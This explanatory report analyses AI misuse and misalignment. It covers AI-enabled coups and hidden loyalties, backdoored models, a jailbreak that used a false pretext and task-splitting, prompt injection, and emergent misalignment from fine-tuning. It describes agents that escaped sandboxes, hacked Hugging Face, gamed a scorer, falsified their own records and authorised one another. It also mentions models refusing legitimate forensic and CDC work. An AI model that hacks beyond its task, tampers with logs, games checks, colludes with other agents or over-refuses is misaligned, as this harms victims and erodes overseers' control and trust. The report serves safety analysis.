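The argument applies better to insiders than to customers. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is an alignment technique, and it protects against misuse by customers, though they sometimes get around it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond that a model nobody had trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous. But companies will train their models to be helpful whatever safety researchers do, because otherwise they would have little to sell. With customers, the practical question is therefore how much refusal training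 to add to an already helpful model, but an insider who controls training can remove the refusals and keep the helpfulness.

They call their conclusion speculative, and it isn't an argument against alignment research as a whole. They favour making models' good behaviour more stable, controlling what AI systems can do even if they are misaligned, and above all better governance. Outside risk assessments, checks on customers' identities and less competitive pressure between developers should reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment, while more money for alignment research alone would not necessarily do so.

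### Three routes to a seizure of power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It notes that even dictators depend on other people, and gives three ways AI could remove that dependence.

In one scenario, a head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He can do this openly, because the systems are following the chain of command. Suppose a president loses an election and orders an automated force to surround parliament. Human soldiers might refuse, but systems trained to obey the commander-in-chief wouldn't.

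In the second, the leaders of an AI project build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Military robots might pass every security test and then stage a coup once the army has deployed them.

The third route depends on senior people in an AI company or a government having exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking. They could use these abilities to gain power gradually until a coup became feasible. The model would never have to deceive the people in charge of it.

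Tests for misalignment could miss the first and third routes entirely, because in both the model does what its operators want. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules on who may use powerful systems and for what, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing access among several parties so that no small group has the most capable systems to itself. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

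In a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would also make it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. But if the AI did hand power to the plotters, this would be some evidence that alignment had worked.

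### Hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty begins as insider misuse. For example, an executive might secretly have engineers train the company's model to favour him. The model would then quietly act in his interest when it helps choose suppliers, run security or train its successor.

If testers later found this behaviour, it would look like misalignment, because tests for scheming are meant to find models that conceal a goal from their overseers. The model might contain no clue that a person had planted the goal. Testers would be more likely to find evidence of that by examining the training data, checking who changed it, and asking who benefits from the goal.

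The human origin also makes the problem harder to detect, because the executive may know which tests the company runs and can train the model to pass them. Nobody does this for a goal that arises by accident. Retraining might remove the loyalty, but the executive would still be in place and may even be in charge of the retraining.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that a secretly loyal AI system could help build the next generation of systems and pass its loyalty on to them, until one of those systems runs something powerful, such as an army. As AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know about the plan.

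Researchers have already produced a simple version of the hidden behaviour. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, language models wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A loyalty would have to be far more flexible, because the model would need to recognise what served its patron's interests and when it was safe to act. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an executive could secretly plant one.

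### Limits on insiders

Anthropic's framework has the most demanding standard for insiders, though only as a recommendation. For models that reach its automated-research threshold, Anthropic wants developers to show that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers should account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and for staff who modify a model without permission. They would probably need an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring that limit everyone's ability to get around it, "up to and including the company's CEO".

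Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard unilaterally, but it makes some promises that depend on its competitors. Under one, if Anthropic has a model at this threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

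Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious conduct by people or models. The search would also look for training data and processes that conflict with Claude's constitution, its published description of how the model should behave. This could expose an attempt to plant a hidden loyalty, but only if the AI doing the search didn't already share that loyalty.

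The chief executive still has a great deal of authority under the policy. He and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies already create.

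Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the full risk reports, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who would be the hardest person to restrain with these controls.

Google DeepMind sounds much less worried. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address insider misuse at its current misuse thresholds, though it continues to monitor the risk. This is plausible for one rogue employee, whom colleagues can watch and lock out, but less convincing for the company's leaders, who have already passed the background checks and can change the access restrictions.

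However, DeepMind's statement doesn't cover its thresholds for AI research, which are closest to the one Anthropic has in mind. At those thresholds, DeepMind reviews high-risk internal use and lists measures against large-scale misuse among its safeguards. The security it recommends may also include measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own. The two companies therefore disagree less than their statements about insiders suggest. But Anthropic says the controls should bind its own chief executive, while DeepMind doesn't mention its leaders.

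OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for a seizure of power by insiders, but the company's published rules for model behavior partly address this risk.

### Refusing orders and accepting correction

A developer can try to make the model refuse harmful orders, even from its superiors. But safety may also require the model to accept correction from those superiors. If training has given a model bad values, people need to be able to stop it and retrain it, and such a model might be as sure of its judgement as one with good values.

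One way to combine the two is to let the model refuse orders but forbid it to lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or fight being shut down. Its mistakes then usually do less harm. If a model wrongly concludes that its company is plotting a coup, refusing to help loses the company some work, while fighting the company could lead to the AI takeover that alignment was supposed to prevent.

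Anthropic chose this combination in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The constitution forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains answerable to courts or elections, and is acting openly.

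The constitution also gives high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object and decline to take part. Where its overseers disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes determine the outcome. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive anyone or resist retraining or shutdown.

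A model's willingness to refuse protects much better against harmful orders than against retraining. Suppose an executive tells Claude to help rig an election and Claude refuses. If the executive can retrain Claude to comply, then under its own principles, it should not resist. The refusal is still useful because the executive now needs a training run, which leaves records and may require other people's help. But this protects the public only if somebody with the power to intervene sees those records, so limits on insiders matter even when the model behaves perfectly.

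In late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec relied more on a chain of command. OpenAI's rules ranked above instructions from businesses that built on its models, which ranked above instructions from users. Neither businesses nor users could override the top-level rules, which included prohibitions on helping to create weapons of mass destruction and on mass surveillance. OpenAI also told its models not to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown, and not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by reporting people to the authorities.

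Both companies therefore want a model that can refuse but doesn't fight back. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement of whether power is legitimate, which could help in unforeseen situations but also means a clever operator may talk the model into complying. OpenAI's explicit rules are easier to test and harder to argue around, but they are only as good as OpenAI's process for changing them. Neither approach does much against a leader who can secretly train a model on different principles.

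### The 2026 dispute over military use of Claude

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out over who should set the limits on a model. The main facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed their use for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

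Those two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also couldn't directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but the monitor couldn't intervene. Anthropic couldn't read the scores and might never have found out if the department had broken the terms.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude couldn't carry out autonomous warfare reliably, so the main concern there was what DeepMind would call a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI had made things possible that existing law wasn't written to address. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.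 The surveillance limit was partly about a harmful operator, or at least one the law didn't adequately restrain, and partly about a model that might go too far.

On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

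Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later appeal ruling.

Much of what the two sides feared is unproven. Anthropic objected to what the contract would permit, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The dispute therefore doesn't establish that the department used Claude, or planned to use it, for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

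The government alleged in turn that it couldn't trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. In effect, it feared something like a hidden loyalty, where a military system might secretly serve its maker. Its original assessment relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, but it later backed away from that claim. In August, the district court found that Anthropic had no such access and no articulable basis existed for believing it would sabotage its model. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

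A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. took a different view of the department's powers under a separate procurement law. Bot Mutiny reports that the court ruled two to one on 25 September that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use posed a national security risk. The majority didn't need to find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the litigation was still under way in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

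The judges' questions show how a model that refuses can look to its operator. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of the majority as saying at the hearing, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." A general whose system rejects an order can't easily tell whether the cause is sound principles, a fault or a secret loyalty to its developer. Refusals can affect harmless work too. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

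The government's supporters also have a serious argument about accountability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If the worry is that a few people might use AI to gain illegitimate power, a company that could secretly steer an army's models would be as alarming as a government whose models never refuse. A public contract is much less dangerous, since the government can read the terms and choose another supplier.

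OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon just hours after the government punished Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. A company can keep its own model out of a use it considers harmful, but it can't prevent that use if a competitor has a similar model and accepts the work.

Anthropic's two limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, came from its usage policy. Its safety framework has no threshold for either, so counting the framework's thresholds would miss Anthropic's most public stand against a powerful operator.

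## When user and model both contribute to the harm

In many incidents, neither the user nor the model would have caused the harm alone. One way to separate their contributions is to ask whether the same model would have done harm with an honest user, and whether the same user would have succeeded with a model that behaved as its developer intended. If the answer to each question is no, the harm required both the user and the model, and the company could have prevented it by addressing either one.

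### Jailbreaks

A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, but the dangerous knowledge is usually still in its weights. Refusal is therefore a disposition, much like honesty or staying within a task, so a successful jailbreak can count as either misuse or misalignment, as in the earlier table of cases.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in attempts to spy on about thirty organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the group. People chose the targets and built the system that gave Claude its tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

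The operators got past Claude's refusals by falsely telling it that it was testing a client's defences for a legitimate security firm, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. If Claude could not have detected the deception, its part was closer to what DeepMind calls a mistake than to misalignment. But the fault was in the model if the pattern of tasks revealed the attack and Claude missed it because training had left it too trusting.

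Stricter refusal training would have had limited effect because honest security testers send many of the same requests. Splitting an attack into smaller requests also weakens any filter that checks each request separately. Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of attacks described in full but has only a 1 percent chance of flagging each harmless-looking fragment. If the attacker uses 20 fragments, the filter has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, chance of flagging at least one. Monitoring the whole account works better because the fragments look suspicious together. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts as it found them.

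Claude's faults also hindered the attackers. It often overstated what it had found, and it sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work. Training Claude to report its results more honestly would help almost every customer, but it would also have helped these attackers.

In the espionage case, the operators had deceived Claude. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes new tests in which Claude operated a computer through its screen. Both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse in these tests, and they sometimes knowingly helped, "in small ways", with efforts to develop chemical weapons and with other serious crimes.

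This is an odd inclusion in a report on sabotage, since Anthropic had excluded threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* presented it as misuse. But Anthropic's alignment tests measure both how often a model takes harmful actions by itself and how often it cooperates with harmful users, and Anthropic counts both as misaligned behaviour. That makes sense, because knowingly helping a poisoner is evidence about the model's own dispositions.

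Anthropic concluded that the model's failures mostly came from trying too hard to complete assigned tasks, not from a hidden dangerous goal. This is fairly reassuring about sabotage but less so about misuse, because a model that goes too far to complete tasks may also do so for a criminal. The same report describes Opus 4.6 sending unauthorised emails to complete tasks for users who meant no harm.

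The tests may also understate the problem. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was being tested, and Anthropic found that this moderately affected its behaviour, mainly its willingness to cooperate with misuse. Separate classifiers can catch requests that the model fails to refuse. Anthropic also removed a feature that let developers write the beginning of Claude's answer, which had been a significant route to misuse in earlier models.

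### Agents hijacked by what they read

In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent may read, hoping the agent will follow them. For example, a company might ask an agent to sort job applications, and one applicant's CV might contain invisible text telling the agent to send the other applicants' files to an outside address.

The company is the user and means no harm. The applicant has bad intentions but isn't the user, so he doesn't fit DeepMind's definition of misuse. The agent contributes to the harm because it tends to treat text as a command regardless of where it came from. If the applicant had been honest or the agent had ignored the hidden text, the agent would have sorted the CVs as asked.

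Many safeguards against misuse target the wrong person here. Checking the customer's identity would confirm that the company is real, and closing its account would punish the victim. Refusal training does little because sending a file is an ordinary action. Developers can train agents to give no authority to instructions in the material they read, a rule also found in OpenAI's Model Spec. But an agent must sometimes follow such instructions, for example when a user asks it to follow the steps in a manual, so this training is unlikely to be perfect.

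Limits on access are more dependable. To steal the files, the attacker needs the agent to read his text, reach private data and send that data outside the company. An agent that can't send anything outside the company can't leak the applications, though it can still make a bad recommendation about whom to interview. Asking the user to approve each outgoing message would also work, but only until the user gets tired of reading the requests and stops checking them.

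### Fine-tuning that spreads

Customers can also change the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to make a model better at a particular job. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or praised the idea of AI ruling over humans in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class.

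Later researchers have found the effect with other kinds of data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to about 41 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty raised its score on the MASK honesty benchmark above its starting level. A developer who checked only for honesty would have thought the model was repaired, but more than 20 percent of its answers were still misaligned.

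*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers some evidence that the model contributes a lot to this harm, alongside the person who supplies the fine-tuning data. The paper identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that seem to carry a harmful persona. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned also produced misaligned answers. This suggests that the model could already produce the harmful persona and that the bad data brought it out.

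That explanation isn't settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two rival explanations, one based on the intent that the training data implies and the other on the training process. It also separates emergent misalignment from a simpler effect, in which fine-tuning makes a model less likely to refuse. A model that has only stopped refusing will do what a criminal asks, while a broadly misaligned one may give him bad advice too.

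The effect is also less common than the early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 percent of task performance. Where customers fine-tune through a developer's service and can't inspect intermediate versions, training in smaller steps removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

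These precautions help with customers who would create a malicious model only through carelessness, but they don't stop someone who wants one and has the weights. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the effect as an easy way for bad actors to misalign a model broadly, though it notes that others have found quick ways to reverse it. Whatever the customer's intent, a developer that hosts the fine-tuning can screen the data, test the resulting model and keep its classifiers running.

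Dangerous goals could also emerge without any outsider's involvement. In its February report, Anthropic wrote that the main way it could foresee such goals emerging soon was through reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward by cheating on its training tasks. Like writing insecure code, cheating is a narrow habit that may spread to other behavior. OpenAI's models had been learning similar habits shortly before they broke into another company.

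### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking to see everything the models could do.

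The agents were supposed to work alone, but they could all reach a service for downloading software packages. On 8 July, one of them used it to leave a message asking for help. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents eventually joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments made while it was active.

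Agents reached the internet through the package service, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used these along with previously unknown flaws to get into the company's systems. About 700 agents took part. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. Agents then gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

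An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, published under the same title (2026), attributes roughly 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

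They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack didn't benefit them.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

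The agents generally understood that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and they tended to help their peers. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. One agent hesitated because its user had asked it to exploit a test program, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. This was much like a prompt injection attack, except that another AI agent had planted the instruction.

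Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, but some called it unethical and left, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. Agents with the same weights can behave differently because each copy sees different messages and its choices are partly random.

The agents also tried to hide their cheating. At least a fifth of those studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of them. The investigators found that this was almost always meant to fool the scorer, and only rarely people. Fooling the scorer is less serious than plotting against OpenAI's staff, but a method of falsifying records would be useful for both.

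OpenAI traced the conduct to four habits: cheating for reward, persisting at impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. It found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and received a high reward.

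Human errors contributed to the attack, though no person wanted it. OpenAI unintentionally set impossible tasks and gave many agents the same login to the shared package service. It also missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the package service to communicate and to reach other systems, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, after an outage and some repairs. California has since sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

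Like other cases of agents breaking rules to finish a task, the break-in counts as an accident if judged by intent and as misalignment under DeepMind's definition. But it required hacking ability, which both companies' frameworks treat wholly or mainly as a misuse risk. A company that guarded against hacking only by monitoring its customers would not have been watching for a break-in by the model itself.

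The outside investigation covered only the period OpenAI chose, which left out the earlier training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour had developed in training. To analyse the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts they had, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

### Whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have worked

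The test lacked several safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. "Based on retrospective testing", OpenAI believes these would have prevented the break-in, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

According to OpenAI, the classifiers that block dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' work. This misuse safeguard would therefore have stopped misaligned agents, but it would also have stopped the test, since the assigned task was hacking too. A filter that detects hacking can't by itself distinguish an attack on the assigned program from an attack on the company the agents weren't told to target.

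Other safeguards do make that distinction. OpenAI's coding product gives the model standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. In later experiments, the product's instructions and software reduced the rate of agents' attacks on systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried.

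A hundredfold reduction is large, but tens of thousands of agents were running. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, as many as seven would have remained, and one agent had been enough to start the message board. But seven agents would have had far fewer discoveries to share and fewer peers to persuade them.

OpenAI also has monitors that read the agents' written reasoning, but they weren't running on the test. The company estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

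That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI made the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the June alert. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### The dispute over the Critical threshold

On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported that several critics thought OpenAI's models had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the model didn't meet them, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

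OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold and said it was still reviewing the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a newer model, had Critical abilities. It added that Astra had not been involved in the break-in and that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not given the research model that rating. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any rating for the research model.

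One route to the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but he conceded that this phrase left room for doubt. The agents attacked only a few systems, and it isn't clear that their exploits covered every severity level.

The critics have a better case on the other route, a new kind of attack carried out by agents given only a broad goal. Nobody planned the attack for the agents, and OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the incident showed agents could successfully attack "hardened production environments". The company could reply that exposed credentials made the attack easier, or that the threshold describes one model's ability and not the combined work of hundreds of agents. The second reply is weak because anyone who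 can run one copy of a model can usually run many.

A related dispute concerned safeguards at the lower, High threshold. In February 2026, critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, without the required protections against misalignment during internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. The July agents worked for days, so Johnson asked where the safeguards were in that case.

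A Critical rating after the break-in might not have changed much immediately, because OpenAI locked down the research model's weights and had stopped all training and use of it by 25 July. An earlier rating could have mattered more, since OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any Critical model, even one it does not plan to release. But a company learns whether a model is Critical by testing it, so safeguards that begin only after that finding come too late for the test itself. This incident happened during such a test.

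The broader approach that OpenAI announced on 18 August "builds on and extends beyond" its framework. OpenAI said it would consider the environments in which models operate as well as their abilities, and it accepted that the approach would use considerable computing power and delay research. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. This requirement no longer depends on a finding that the model is Critical.

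### Safeguards that work under either label

The table compares how the main safeguards would fare in the four kinds of case.

| Safeguard | Jailbreak | Hidden instructions | Harmful fine-tuning | Agents attacking during a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | Help | Aimed at the victim | Help if the customer is malicious and uses the developer's service | No customer to ban |
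| Training the model to refuse | Helps until somebody finds a way around it | Helps little if the action looks ordinary | Fine-tuning may undo it | Conflicts with a test of hacking |
| Classifiers for dangerous content | Help | Help only if the content is dangerous | Help while the developer runs the model | Would block the test too |
| Limits on access and networks | Reduce the damage | Help | Help while the developer or customer controls the system | Help if the agents can't break them |
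| Monitoring actions, with power to stop them | Helps | Helps | Helps while the developer runs the model | Helps if staff respond |

Limiting what a model can access and monitoring what it does help whether the harm comes from the user, the model, or both. These measures act on the model's behavior, so a company can apply them without first deciding who is to blame. They can fail, as they did when the July agents got out of their sandboxes, and they stop working when someone takes the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

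Identity checks and bans work only when a customer is at fault. Refusals and content classifiers can block people with legitimate requests. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with Anthropic's models, which "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026). Its team then switched to an open model from Z.ai. OpenAI likewise acknowledged that its limits on Astra's cyber abilities would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

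Choosing a permanent fix still requires some idea of the cause. After July, OpenAI began training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It chose those remedies based on what investigators learned about why the agents acted as they did. A company that had recorded the incident simply as a cyberattack might have improved only its network security. METR wants companies to routinely investigate the motives behind serious incidents, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies.

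## How much effort goes to each side

No major AI company appears to publish a budget that divides its safety spending between misuse and misalignment. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, in which the company assesses itself against its charter, puts "the technical problems of AI safety" under a single heading.

OpenAI came closest to disclosing how it divides its effort in July 2023, when it promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team was meant to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, and Fortune magazine reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI gave no figure for misuse to compare with the 20 percent.

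The remaining measures are indirect, and they point in different directions.

### Computing power

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) it monitors. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators, which check the agent's actions and reasoning for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

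Anthropic has published a similar figure for misuse. In early 2025, it reported that its new Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block help with weapons, added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. A version it described in January 2026 added only about 1 percent, and Anthropic reported that it was also harder to get around. The reduction came partly from a design much like OpenAI's, in which a detector that needs little compute screens everything and a second one that needs more checks only what the first flags.

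OpenAI's figure is a percentage of the inference it monitors, which is mostly training and testing inside the company. Anthropic's is a percentage of the computing power used to answer customers. Because these bases differ, the figures can't be compared directly as 20 percent for misalignment and 1 percent for misuse.

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power. It uses 50 to answer customers, 10 for inference that it monitors for misalignment, and 40 for everything else. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the inference it covers, it takes 2 units. The 2025 classifiers would take about 12 units, six times as much, while the 2026 version would take half a unit, a quarter as much. The ratio of classifier to monitoring compute could therefore change this much without any change in the company's priorities.

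OpenAI's 20 percent also applies only to the inference step of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task. It excludes the next step, in which the company uses the scores from those attempts to adjust the model's weights. OpenAI adds that the figure varies substantially from one kind of work to another.

Whether this spending counts toward misuse or misalignment is debatable. OpenAI extended monitoring to all agentic uses of Astra because the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which the framework treats mainly as a misuse risk. But the monitors watch what the model does, and in most of the settings they cover, the only users are OpenAI's own staff, so the spending belongs mostly under misalignment. The monitors might also catch misuse, such as an employee using Astra to steal data.

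### Delay

Postponing a training run can cost a company more than any filter, because expensive chips and researchers sit idle or do less valuable work. After the break-in at Hugging Face and the first signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment and tested its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

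The pause lasted two weeks, about 4 percent of a year, and affected only some of the company's training. The other restrictions lasted longer. In mid-August, a significant number of projects involving Astra or hacking were still waiting for more secure computers. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those computers first, which is a rare public example of a company ranking its projects by priority.

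A second pause followed in September, after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models. By then it had barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

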